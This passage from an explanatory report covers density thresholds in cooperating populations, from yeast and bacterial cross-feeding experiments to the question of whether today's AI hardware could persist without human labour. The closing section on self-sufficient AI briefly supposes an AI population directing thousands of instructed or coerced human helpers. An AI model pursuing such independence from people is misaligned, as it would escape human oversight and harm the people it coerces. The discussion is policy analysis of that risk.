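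At a factor of 250, the cultures always reached a stable density. Between 500 and 1,600, cultures that started above a critical density survived and those that started below it died out, though results varied among those that started close to it. As the factor rose, the stable density fell and the critical density increased until they met, as the two equilibria do in the table of death rates. At higher factors, every culture collapsed.

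To test how much disturbance the cultures could take, the team then let them settle at fixed dilution factors and exposed them to 30 grams of salt per litre for one day. Cultures at low dilution factors recovered, but those at higher factors fell below the critical density and died out, even though they would have persisted without the salt.

For the warning signs, they followed at least 46 replicate cultures at each factor for five days after the cultures had settled:

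| Measure | Change as the fold approached |
|---|---|
| Variation relative to the mean | rose more than fourfold |
| Standard deviation | more than doubled |
| Autocorrelation time | rose from under 2 days to more than a week |
| Skewness (lopsidedness of the fluctuations) | no systematic change |

The first two began to rise substantially at a factor of about 1,000 and the third above 1,200, well before the fold.

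This is strong evidence that critical slowing down happens in living populations near a fold. But the experiment used one cooperating species, so it tested an Allee effect, not a mutualism. The design also made warning signs unusually easy to detect, because the researchers could compare dozens of identical cultures under constant conditions, whereas someone monitoring a forest has only one history to study, under changing conditions. Dai and colleagues noted that the long series of observations needed to detect these signs are often hard to obtain in the field.

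Even in the laboratory, populations are hard to measure close to a fold. In a later yeast experiment, reported in *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, cultures were stable at a dilution factor of 1,400 and died out at 1,600. The team had to fit a model to place the fold at about 1,505 because, near the fold, random variation and slow recovery make it harder to tell a stable culture from one that will die out.

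### When warning signs fail

*Foreseeing the future of mutualistic communities beyond collapse* found that, in simulated mutualistic communities whose species competed only weakly, a growing asymmetry in the species' fluctuations nearly always preceded a collapse. The direction of the fluctuations also indicated which species would lose and which would gain.

Field records have been much less encouraging. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined plankton records from nine lakes for abrupt changes with the features of a fold, including two separate states and a different path back. Only four of the 18 cases (plant and animal plankton in each lake) qualified. They also tested the warning signs on 44 series that led up to a change and 242 that did not. Most signs did no better than chance. Methods that combined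 several species did slightly better than those that used one, and a machine-learning model trained to recognise approaching transitions did poorly.

Such failures happen partly because many abrupt changes don't involve a slow approach to a fold. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes list three other routes. A random disturbance can push a population across the threshold early, conditions can change faster than the population can follow, or a single shock can cause the collapse on its own. Recovery doesn't have to slow down before any of these. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes also describe models in which recovery speeds up before a transition and the usual warning signs fall instead of rising.

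Measuring the wrong quantity can hide a warning sign. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, analysed a measurement that mixes the quantity approaching its fold with another that fluctuates steadily. If the steady part starts with ten times the variance of the critical part, and the critical part's variance then rises 3.8-fold, the total variance rises by only about a quarter, from 11 to 13.8. The sign does become clear eventually, but perhaps too late to be useful, so its absence is not evidence of safety. Anyone who takes the mixed measurement at face value will also overestimate the distance to the fold.

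Honey bees illustrate several of these problems together. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) used records from ten hives in northern Italy. Five had heavy infestations of the mite *Varroa destructor* and eventually collapsed, while treatment kept the other five nearly free of mites. Bees in a strong colony keep the hive's temperature steady, so sensors recorded it every 20 minutes as a substitute for counting the bees, which nobody can do that often.

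The team scored each sign by how often it would rank a hive that later failed as more at risk than one that survived, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Sign | Daily averages | 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Five hives in each group make 25 possible pairs, so even the best score means ranking only 16 or 17 of them correctly. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in both the doomed hives and the healthy ones. Temperature was also a poor stand-in for the number of bees, because it sometimes held steady while a colony shrank.

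More frequent readings would not have solved the problem. In simulations of a standard colony model, Proverbio and colleagues found no lasting, statistically significant sign in a year of data at any sampling rate. Signs became detectable after about 1,600 days, or more than four years, but mites can destroy a colony in one or two. The three colony models they analysed have a smooth threshold and no fold, so the mean falls steadily towards zero, which may be why it did best.

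Simple counts also provide much of the information in the two-way example, if they cover the right population. When d₂ reaches 0.19, the second population has lost 48 percent of its original density and the first only 28 percent. Someone who counted only the first would see a moderate decline in a population whose own death rate had not changed, and would have little reason to suspect that a further rise of just over 0.01 in its partner's death rate would eliminate both.

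## Testing for a threshold in the laboratory

Dai and colleagues worked with a single yeast species, but testing whether dependence between two populations produces a threshold requires two populations that each die out alone. Biologists can make such a pair from microbes by disabling one gene in each of two strains. For example, a yeast strain that cannot make the amino acid lysine grows only where its surroundings contain it. If a second strain releases lysine and needs something the first strain releases, each is an obligate partner of the other. Biologists call this exchange of nutrients cross-feeding.

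Microbes also avoid most of the problems that made the field cases hard to interpret. They divide within hours, so a declining population disappears in days instead of decades, and no newcomers can enter a sealed tube. If the two strains carry fluorescent proteins of different colours, a machine can count them separately. The experimenter chooses both starting densities and can repeat each combination many times.

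### The procedure

1. Grow each strain alone in the medium planned for the pair and confirm that it dies out. Then add the nutrient it lacks and confirm that it grows, which rules out the possibility that something else in the medium is killing it.
2. Mix the strains at many starting densities and ratios under the same conditions, with several cultures for each start.
3. Repeat step 2 with more or less dilution, or with more or less of the missing nutrients.

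If there is a threshold, cultures that start dense in step 2 should survive and those that start sparse should die out. If every culture dies, the partners may help each other too little to coexist at any density. If every culture survives, they may all have started above the threshold. Step 3 tests whether the threshold moves as the model predicts. Harsher conditions should raise it until no culture survives at any starting density, and milder ones should lower it and eventually remove it.

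Dilution acts like a death rate, as in the experiment by Dai and colleagues. Keeping one tenth of a culture each day amounts to an average loss rate of ln 10, or about 2.3 per day.

### A yeast pair that cannot live apart

Shou, Ram and Vilar (2007), in *Synthetic cooperation in engineered yeast populations*, built an obligate pair from two strains of budding yeast that cannot mate with each other. The red strain needs adenine, a building block of DNA, and overproduces lysine. The yellow strain needs lysine and overproduces adenine. *Disentangling strictly self-serving mutations from win-win mutations in a mutualistic microbial community* reports that most of this adenine leaves the cell as a related compound, which the red strain can also use.

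The overproduction was essential. When Shou and colleagues mixed strains that had the same defects but made only normal amounts of the nutrient the other strain needed, the cells grew for a while on what they had stored and then died out. With overproduction, mixtures that started at about 100,000 cells per millilitre grew to about 50 million.

Suppose one yellow cell supplies enough adenine over its lifetime to make x red cells, and one red cell supplies enough lysine to make y yellow cells. Each yellow cell then leads to xy new yellow cells, so the pair can persist only if xy exceeds 1. Shou and colleagues measured xy at about 22.

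Even with that large a surplus, a sparse pair can fail, because nutrients released by a few cells are too dilute for the others to take up quickly enough. Without their nutrients, yellow cells also began to die much sooner than red cells, after about 10 hours rather than about 70. The red cells released their lysine as they died, and by then most of the yellow cells were already dead. Shou and colleagues measured each strain on its own and calculated that the red population had to reach about 60,000 cells per millilitre for its lysine to save the remaining yellow cells. They then tested the calculated boundary on mixed cultures.

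| Starting point | Cultures that survived |
|---|---|
| At least ten times above the boundary | all |
| Near the boundary, with 11,000 cells of each strain per millilitre | two of three |
| Well below the boundary | none |

Cultures with identical starts near the boundary had different outcomes, as expected if chance can push a pair across the separatrix. Most starts had only three to five cultures, so the experiment locates the boundary only roughly. But the team had predicted the boundary's position before mixing the strains, which makes the result much more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards.

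Well above the boundary, the pair survived starting ratios from one red cell per 100,000 yellow cells to 10,000 red cells per yellow cell. Dying yellow cells release adenine, so even a few red cells can multiply past the density they need. In longer cultures that started at ratios of 1,000 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 1,000, the ratio swung back and forth before settling between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1.

### From partners to competitors

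A second yeast pair exchanges the amino acids tryptophan and leucine. In *Resource Availability Modulates the Cooperative and Competitive Nature of a Microbial Cross-Feeding*, Hoek, Axelrod and colleagues (2016) diluted the culture tenfold each day into fresh medium containing chosen amounts of both amino acids. This regular loss of cells makes the experiment closer to the equations than an undisturbed culture would be.

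Grown alone, one strain needed at least 2 micromolar tryptophan to survive the dilution, and the other needed at least 32 micromolar leucine. (One micromolar is a millionth of a mole per litre.) To make the mutualism obligate for both strains, the team supplied only 1 micromolar tryptophan and 8 micromolar leucine. They started cultures from 48 combinations of cell density and strain ratio, with the total number of cells varying over four orders of magnitude and the ratio over eight. Cultures that started with too few cells or too lopsided a ratio died out, while the rest slowly approached a stable density.

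The ratio settled near 1 to 1 long before the total number of cells stopped changing. The two-population model predicts this because its saddle point pulls the ratio of the two populations toward its own value but pushes their total away.

Hoek and colleagues also varied the supply across 16 levels, always with eight times as much leucine as tryptophan. The relation between the strains changed repeatedly:

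| Tryptophan and leucine supplied (micromolar) | Relation |
|---|---|
| none | both die out |
| 1 and 8 | both obligate |
| 2 and 16 | only the leucine-needing strain is obligate |
| 8 and 64 | neither is obligate, but both gain |
| 32 and 256 | the tryptophan-needing strain does worse than it would alone |
| highest levels | one strain displaces the other |

The strains are almost identical genetically, so they compete for everything else in the medium. *Quartet* (2026) reanalysed these data because the two strains help each other and compete at the same time. When the medium supplies plenty of both amino acids, the strains gain nothing from each other's help and only compete.

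The pair has a threshold only within a narrow range of amino acid supply. In the model that Hoek and colleagues fitted loosely to the pair, both strains die out at a supply of 0.08 (in the model's units), whatever their starting numbers. At 0.09 the outcome depends on the starting numbers, and at 0.13 both strains always survive. The threshold disappears just above 0.12, slightly above the supply at which the strain that needs tryptophan can live alone. This matches the earlier result for one obligate and one facultative partner. In the experiment, the obligate pair collapsed when the medium contained neither amino acid, so it needed some supply from outside.

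### Why dilution creates the threshold

*Mutualistic cross-feeding in microbial systems generates bistability via an Allee effect* (Vet, Gelens and Gonze, 2020) shows mathematically how nutrients and dilution combine to produce a threshold. It models a chemostat, a stirred vessel in which fresh medium flows in as fast as the mixture flows out. The team used hypothetical constants and did not test the model on living cultures.

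Each of the two species in the model needs two nutrients to grow. One, the substrate, comes only from the inflow. The partner species releases the other, and the inflow also contains a little of it. When both nutrients are scarce, growth is roughly proportional to the product of their concentrations.

The next step replaces the concentrations with population densities. Once the vessel has run for long enough, the nutrients that have entered or formed in it and not flowed out are either still dissolved or inside cells. A species therefore has less substrate as it becomes denser. It has less of the exchanged nutrient as it becomes denser itself, and more as its partner becomes denser. If both species have the same constants and the same density N, the per-capita growth rate of each is

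g(C − N)(P + (q − 1)N) − D

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| g | scale of the growth rate | 1 |
| C | density at which the substrate runs out | 1 |
| P | density that the exchanged nutrient in the inflow could support | 0.1 |
| q | exchanged nutrient released per new cell, divided by the amount a new cell consumes | 2 |
| D | dilution rate | varies |

With these values the growth rate is (1 − N)(0.1 + N) − D. The first bracket falls as the populations grow denser because they use up the substrate. The second rises because each species releases more of the exchanged nutrient than its partner consumes.

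| Density of each species | No dilution | D = 0.05 | D = 0.2 | D = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.10 | −0.25 |
| 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.35 |

Without dilution, per-capita growth is slowest when the species are rare or very dense, but it never turns negative at low density. This is a weak Allee effect. Dilution reduces per-capita growth by the same amount at every density. At D = 0.05, sparse populations still grow. At D = 0.2, they shrink while populations of intermediate density grow, so the Allee effect is strong, with a threshold at 0.13 and a stable density of 0.77. At D = 0.35, populations shrink at every density.

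A threshold exists when D lies between gCP and g(q − 1)(C + P/(q − 1))²/4, which here are 0.1 and about 0.30. The lower limit, gCP, is the growth rate that a few cells would have without a partner, living on what the inflow provides. Each species can therefore survive alone only when D is below 0.1. In this report's terms, dilution creates the threshold by turning two facultative partners into obligate ones. Adding amino acids had the opposite effect on Hoek and colleagues' yeast.

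There is a threshold only if q is greater than 1. If cells consume more of the exchanged nutrient than they release, the second bracket also falls with density, and growth is fastest when the species are rare, as in logistic growth. With q = 0.5 and D = 0.05, the populations grow from any starting density and settle at about 0.09. If D is above 0.1, they always die out. When the two species have different ratios, the product of the ratios has to exceed 1. This product is equivalent to the round of help in Shou's yeast, which came to about 22. Cells can release more nutrient than their partner consumes without violating conservation of mass, because they build the extra nutrient from the substrate.

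Vet and colleagues also simulated the full equations, raising the dilution rate in steps. The populations collapsed at 0.24 and kept falling after the rate returned to 0.16. They grew again only at 0.08, where the inflow could sustain each species alone.

The simplified formula overstates how fast cells grow when nutrients are plentiful. In one comparison with the full equations, the dilution rate that made survival impossible was about half what the formula predicted. The full equations still produced the same sequence, from certain survival to a threshold to certain extinction. A laboratory could use the formula to choose which conditions to test, but not to predict the exact dilution rate at which a real pair will collapse.

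### Pairs that are not well mixed

The two yeast experiments are good evidence that simple, well-mixed pairs have a threshold when both partners are obligate. In soil or the gut, cells cluster and nutrients spread slowly, so average density may poorly predict how much help a cell receives.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial coordination in a mutually beneficial bacterial community enhances its antibiotic resistance*, tested two *E. coli* strains together without stirring. One strain digests lactose and releases products that the other can eat. The other breaks down the antibiotic ceftriaxone, which would otherwise kill the first. The team kept them in a flat square chamber 1.6 millimetres wide, with lactose and the drug seeping in through gel-filled channels. The strains needed each other only while the drug was present. Without it, the lactose-digesting strain could live alone, but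 the other strain still needed its products.

With the drug present, the team started 46 chambers at different bacterial densities. They measured density by how cloudy the bacteria made the liquid, known as optical density. The pair almost never grew when it started below 1 and almost always grew when it started above 2. Between these values, denser starts were more likely to lead to growth. Only 15 chambers started above 2, so the upper end of the range is less certain than the lower end.

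The strains started out evenly spread, but the drug-resistant bacteria multiplied near the edges, where the drug entered, and the lactose-digesting ones survived in the middle. When Li and colleagues placed the strains in this arrangement from the start, more of the lactose-digesting bacteria survived the first three hours than in an even mixture.

A chamber half as wide needed an optical density of 8 to 16, about eight times as high. In the team's simulation with evenly mixed chemicals, where the cells' positions don't matter, the pair needed almost the same total number of cells in every chamber. Halving the width, which quarters the area, would therefore raise the required density about fourfold. The remaining doubling fits the team's explanation that bacteria in a small space have less room to arrange themselves. In chambers a quarter as wide, the pair did not grow at any density the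 team tried.

*Strong inter-population cooperation leads to partner intermixing in microbial communities* used the yeast pair of Shou and colleagues and found that strongly cooperating strains become intermixed as they grow. A cell in an intermixed cluster may get enough help from its neighbors even when the culture as a whole is sparse. Whether a culture survives at a given average density can therefore depend on how its cells are arranged.

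The distance between cells can matter even in a shaken tube. Ye, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Low initial metabolite production enhances stability in syntrophic bacterial consortia*, studied *E. coli* strains that exchange lysine and arginine. Exchange fell sharply when a membrane separated the strains but let the nutrients through. Cell-free liquid from either strain's culture could not sustain the other strain. A model that assumes every released molecule is equally available to every cell would give a wrong estimate of how much these strains help each other.

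### Errors that create or hide a threshold

Stored nutrients can make a pair that will die out look healthy. Shou's strains without overproduction grew before they died, so a test that ended within a few hours would have wrongly suggested that they could survive. Washing the cells removes the nutrients around them but not those inside, so the experiment has to continue until both have run out. Ending a test too early can also make a viable community look as if it is dying. In one of Li's chambers, the number of bacteria fell for about eight hours before it rose, and the community ended up thriving.

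When cultures start with very few cells, chance failures can look like a density threshold. Suppose each well of a laboratory plate holds 0.2 millilitres and receives each strain at ten cells per millilitre. Each well gets two cells of each strain on average, but by chance about a quarter of the wells will lack at least one strain and fail however well the partners help each other. Testing the same density in a larger volume distinguishes these chance failures from a density threshold, because it adds cells without raising the concentration of the nutrients they exchange. Starting densities can also be too high. *Strengthen or Weaken*, a 2025 review of how cross-feeding evolves, notes that large populations can exhaust their resources.

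Differences between the founding cells are harder to spot. Ye and colleagues started ten mixed cultures at similar ratios, gave them all the same small supplement of amino acids, and moved them to fresh medium every three days. After 27 days, seven had died out and three were still growing. The surviving cultures had begun with lysine-needing cells that produced less for their partners, which may explain why they survived. Without that information, the result would look like what one would expect of a pair that starts close to a separatrix, where chance decides the outcome.

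The team then tested 100 colonies of each strain, all descended from the same engineered ancestor, and found that production varied widely. Pairs founded by low producers recovered after a hundredfold dilution, but pairs founded by high producers reached a lower density than before and died out after further transfers. High producers declined faster, and beyond a certain level extra production added little to the pair's growth, much as the benefit levels off in Wright's model. An experimenter who used high producers for the sparse starts and low producers for the dense ones would find a threshold that might not exist. Using the same founding colonies for every starting density avoids this error.

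The timing of dilution matters as well as its average rate. *Asymmetric interactions and feast–famine cycles drive chaos in microbial populations* (2025) followed 24 cultures in which one *E. coli* strain depended on another but gave nothing essential in return. Tenfold dilution every two days led to a stable mixture with about 1 percent of the dependent strain. Tenfold dilution every ten days, a much lower average rate of loss, led to large, irregular swings over the 90-day experiment. A researcher who counted such a culture only once could mistake a low point for a collapse.

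### When the partners evolve

Microbes evolve within weeks, so the threshold can move while the experiment is running. Shou and colleagues took five cultures of their yeast pair through ten rounds of dilution and regrowth, and compared how far they could dilute each one before and after. At first the pair needed between 1,000 and 10,000 cells per millilitre to recover, but about 70 generations later it needed between 10 and 100. The experiment did not establish whether the cells had become better at surviving starvation, released more nutrients, or released them sooner.

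Evolution destroyed a similar partnership in bacteria. Ye, Yang and Bai (2025), in *Asymmetric metabolic adaptations undermine stability in microbial syntrophy*, grew eight cultures of a pair of strains that exchange lysine and arginine, with no supplement. In short experiments the pair was resilient, and settled at two lysine-needing cells for every arginine-needing one even when either strain started out rare. Over 25 days, or about 35 generations, some lysine-needing cells evolved to make less arginine while still using their partner's lysine. These cells took over and the cultures collapsed, although the medium and dilution had not changed. In the model's terms, the benefit b had fallen for one partner until the pair could no longer persist.

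Whether cells that take nutrients without contributing can spread depends partly on how freely nutrients drift. In the 2026 experiments, Ye and colleagues added a strain that needed both amino acids and supplied neither. It declined in every mixture with low-producing partners but persisted among high producers, whose surplus it could use. Momeni, Waite and Shou found in *Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating* that yeast growing into open space shut out cells that took nutrients without contributing, and that the less a cell contributed, the more completely the others excluded it. Cooperating cells have no such protection in a stirred culture. A threshold measured there on the first day may be too high or too low a month later, so a long experiment needs to end with another measurement.

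## Measuring how far AI systems depend on human labour

Nobody can run the removal test on AI, because it would mean removing all the people. Researchers must instead estimate AI's dependence from what people now do for AI systems and how long each part would last if they stopped. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, described much the same test in a January 2026 essay in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She called an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

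Cotra's test depends on what AI systems do as well as what they could do. A system might be able to run a power plant, but if people were still running all the plants on the day they died, the system could lose its electricity before it took over the work.

### What counts as an AI population

An AI population consists of the running AI systems and the hardware that runs them. Copying a program is quick, but each copy needs a chip to run on, so hardware limits the population. New chips entering service count as births, and chips that fail or go out of use count as deaths.

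In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated how many "digital workers" a company like OpenAI could run. It estimated that OpenAI's model GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens (words and parts of words) a day, then divided that by the number of tokens equal to one person's working day. It calculated the tokens in a working day in two ways. In the first, it assumed that people think at about 380 words a minute for eight hours. In the second, it took software tasks that take people a known time and counted the tokens GPT-5 needed to do them.

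| Method | Tokens per working day | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | about 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 needs for the same tasks | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 million to 24 million |
| Both combined | | about 7 million |

The 90 percent interval around the combined estimate runs from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain, gives about 100,000. All these figures are for a single company and measure an amount of work on tasks that AI can already do, so they do not mean that the company could replace 7 million employees.

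Counting the copies that can run at once gives different numbers again. A report of 2 October 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents based on frontier models, or billions based on efficient open models. The population can therefore grow many times over without new chips if the models become smaller.

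That makes hardware the steadier unit for the removal test. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total computing power of all AI chips sold at more than 15 million times that of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Running them all takes over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI estimates that total computing power tripled in 2025, a per-capita growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.1 a year. The number of chips grew more slowly, because each new chip does more work than an old one.

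### Electricity, cooling and repair

Electricity would probably fail first. A large data centre draws tens to hundreds of megawatts, and its demand can swing quickly enough to challenge the grid's stability, as *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes. It also needs cooling, often with water, and optical links to other sites. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, points out that people run the power plants and make replacements for the countless grid parts that break.

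People arguing about this online have guessed that an unattended grid would fail within days or weeks, but this is not an engineering estimate. The time would vary from place to place. A hydroelectric dam, for example, might keep running longer than a coal plant, which would stop when its coal ran out. Wherever the power failed, every machine that relied on it would stop at once, however new its chips were. The chips would still be intact, though, and unlike fig wasps without figs, they could start again if the power returned.

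With the power on, people in the data centre would mainly be needed for repairs. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) recorded every interruption to a recurring training job at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. There were 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, and hardware caused 78 percent of them. The most common cause was the memory attached to the GPUs. The team estimated that with 100,000 GPUs, something would fail every 18 minutes.

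Most of these failures delay the job but don't destroy machines. Software at Meta finds the faulty server, removes it from the job, brings in a spare and restarts from the last saved copy. Rebooting a server often clears a fault in its operating system. Numerical errors were much harder to deal with. They caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers, and some of those investigations took several days.

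Software can also predict some faults. In *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied maintenance records from a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs. Software problems accounted for 46 percent of the recorded faults, hardware for 41 percent, and the building or its environment for 13 percent. The team's warning system caught 80 percent of overheating faults but only a third of uncorrected memory errors. The typical warning came 17 to 36 hours before the fault, depending on the type.

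Each warning goes to operators, who inspect the machine, move its work elsewhere or schedule maintenance. In live use, ByteDance set the system to raise fewer false alarms because each one creates needless work, including inspection by hand. Automation now does much of the fault detection and can route work around a broken machine, but it doesn't repair the machine. Without technicians, a loose cable or failed fan that could be fixed in minutes would become a permanent loss.

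Networks fail less often than GPUs, but a network failure can take many machines offline. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports figures from Alibaba showing that each month 0.057 percent of the links between servers and their nearest switches fail, and 0.051 percent of those switches crash or have critical errors. Both rates are below 1 percent a year. The paper also reports that H100s go less than a third as long between memory errors as the older A100s, so newer hardware does not necessarily need less attention.

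### How long the chips would last

Published lifespans for AI chips range from two years to more than eight, largely because they measure different things. Some measure how long a chip stays profitable. Fortune (2026) reports an analysis that put the economic life of AI hardware at about three years. In that analysis, an H100 earned $36,000 in its second year but lost over $4,400 in its fourth. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a chip becomes worthless when its electricity and cooling cost more than its output sells for, even if it still works.

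A chip's economic life has no bearing on the removal test, because without people there would be no rents to earn and no better chip arriving next year. An old H100 would be useful until it broke. Accounting figures are not much better as a guide. The South China Morning Post reports that cloud companies used to put the life of chips and servers at about six years, but that was a planning assumption.

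Evidence on how long GPUs physically last is patchy. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traced the popular claim that they last "three years at the most" to an anonymous source quoted in a tweet. As counterevidence, he cited a study of Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled section, more than 95 percent of the GPUs survived for three years. After six years, survival in that section ranged from over 90 percent in the coolest positions to just over 60 percent in the warmest. He also cited one person's claim that a university cluster had lost less than 20 percent of its GPUs in six years. In February 2026, he noted, the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia began making in 2020.

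Other sources give higher failure rates. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* cites a rate of 9 percent a year from Meta's work on its Llama model. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor.

The table applies the earlier formula for a population with a constant loss rate and no births.

| Loss rate | Where it comes from | Left after six years | Time to halve |
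|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in six years | university cluster | 80% | 19 years |
| 40% in six years | warmest positions in Titan's best-cooled section | 60% | 8 years |
| 9% a year | Meta | 57% | 7 years |
| 2% a month | IBM, low | 23% | 3 years |
| 5% a month | IBM, high | 2% | 1 year |

The top two rows count GPUs that failed while technicians maintained everything around them, so they underestimate how quickly GPUs would fail without technicians. The bottom two count faults that people often repaired, which is closer to the right measure, but they may count some machines more than once. A constant failure rate also ignores ageing. Because the stock tripled in 2025, about two-thirds of its computing power was less than a year old by the end of the year, and nobody has yet seen this kind of hardware age in such numbers.

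With people, the stock of computing power grows at a rate of about 1.1 a year. Without them, no new hardware would be added, and the rate would be between −0.04 and −0.6 even if the electricity stayed on. The rate is negative whichever row is right, so AI today is obligately dependent on people.

### Making new hardware

AI systems depend on human labour in two separate ways, to keep existing machines running and to replace them, and replacement needs a much longer chain of work. Cotra's essay traces this chain from mines that produce very pure quartz, through plants that turn the quartz into silicon wafers and lithography machines that etch the wafers into chips, to the buildings that house the chips and the new power sources that run them. AI Impacts describes the chip supply chain as one of the most complicated ever created. Only a few firms can do each step, the steps take place in different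 parts of the world, and much of the knowledge is held only by engineers who learned it on the job.

In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a scholar warns that machines may one day surpass people, and answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce. He points out that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet no one concludes that clover has no reproductive system. He argues that the bee is part of the clover's reproductive system, and that people are part of the machines' system in the same way.

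The comparison with bees pollinating clover fits chip-making well, but in one respect it understates how much AI hardware depends on people. A clover plant that no bee visits still lives out its life, whereas a data centre stops if nobody supplies it with power. AI hardware needs people to keep it running as well as to make more of it.

In a later 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra applied the removal test again, one industry at a time. If nobody could do any farm work, she wrote, tractors and combine harvesters would sit still and output would fall by 100 percent, as it would have a thousand years ago. Better machines have made each farmer far more productive without making farming any less dependent on farmers. She says the same is true of every major sector of the economy.

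She then defined three milestones. A sector reaches adequacy when machines can produce something in it without people, however slowly. It reaches parity when losing the AI systems would slow it more than losing the people, and supremacy when removing the people would speed it up. She thought AI research was very close to adequacy and might have reached it, but that the production of AI, from chip factories to power plants, would get there later because it needs robots and other machinery in many places.

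Adequacy in production would not be enough for self-sufficiency. It means only that machines can build some hardware without people, which may be less than what fails. If 9 percent of the hardware stock failed each year and machines working alone could replace 2 percent of the stock, production would be adequate, but the stock would still halve in about ten years.

### How many people AI needs

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI population. She gave this estimate in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk* with Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. Lee did not dispute it. Thirty million people would be about two for every H100's worth of computing power in the world. But the estimate is only a guess, and Cotra said she wanted a detailed map of the whole chain, with the tasks that people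 and robots do at each step.

Adding up the staff of power companies, grid operators and chip-makers would be a start, but the total would not be the number of workers AI depends on. A power plant with 200 workers might send 5 percent of its output to data centres. If its labour is divided in proportion to the electricity, AI uses ten of those workers. The removal test gives a different number, because the plant can't run on ten people. It may need 80 to stay open, and AI might be able to do without the work of the other 120. A count of payrolls would also leave out the people who make the plant's spare parts and those who grow the workers' food. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised this difficulty when she said it was hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy.

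Cotra and Lee disagreed sharply about how few people an AI population could depend on before it needed none. Cotra asked Lee to imagine an AI population with millions of robots and only thousands of people, who wore cameras and earpieces and followed the AI's instructions. These people would need no training, since the AI would supply the knowledge. Lee thought this might become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but with far more people, probably tens of millions. The remaining jobs would be scattered across the world. If a robot can do 99 percent of the work at a mine in Chile, someone still has to be there for the other 1 percent, and the same problem arises with telephone poles, crawl spaces and forests everywhere.

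Cotra thinks these intermediate numbers matter more to policy than the final one. AI that needed a million people would need the cooperation of much of an economy, but if it needed only a few hundred, willing or coerced helpers might be enough.

### Forecasts of self-sufficient AI

Cotra and Lee agree that no self-sufficient AI population exists now. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that one might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with a less than 10 percent chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never does.

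Much of their disagreement concerns robots. In the debate, Cotra put current production of humanoid robots at thousands or tens of thousands and agreed that they are not very useful yet. Third Way, an American think tank, describes robotics as developing more gradually than chatbots. *Physical AI* (October 2026), a monograph on AI systems that act in the physical world, says that progress still depends on safe and maintainable operation over long periods, and expects the field to need sustained work from engineers and infrastructure operators.

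Cotra suspects that the robots' main weakness is their software. If so, better AI could make existing bodies useful fairly quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can grip an object without crushing it, which is harder for robots than dancing. He is even more concerned about durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days, while a human body can work for decades.

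The number of working robots depends heavily on how long each one lasts. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. After ten years they will have made about 10 million. If each robot lasts a decade, nearly all of them will be working. If each lasts a year, about 5 million will be. If each lasts a week, only about 100,000 will be, and factories will have to keep replacing them. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, so the same production trend could support her forecast or Lee's, depending on how often the robots break.

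Lee also argues from experience that physical technology spreads slowly. Six years before the debate, he saw small wheeled robots delivering lunches at a university and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The robot company has grown a great deal since then, but the robots are still not everywhere, and he does not think they needed a major breakthrough to get there. Waymo has working driverless cars but will still need years to build enough of them and get permission to run them. If someone built a humanoid prototype as capable as a person, he would expect it to take another 10 to 20 years before there were 100 million or more affordable, easily repaired robots.

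He also expects most factories to keep some human workers. A robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid one, and needs a person only to bring it parts. Companies can therefore automate 95 or 99 percent of a job, pay someone to do the rest, and expand the whole operation. If he is right, factory automation could advance rapidly while still depending on people, and the number of humanoid robots would be a better sign of whether that dependence is ending. Cotra would count any kind of automation in the chain as evidence, whether the robots were specialised or general.

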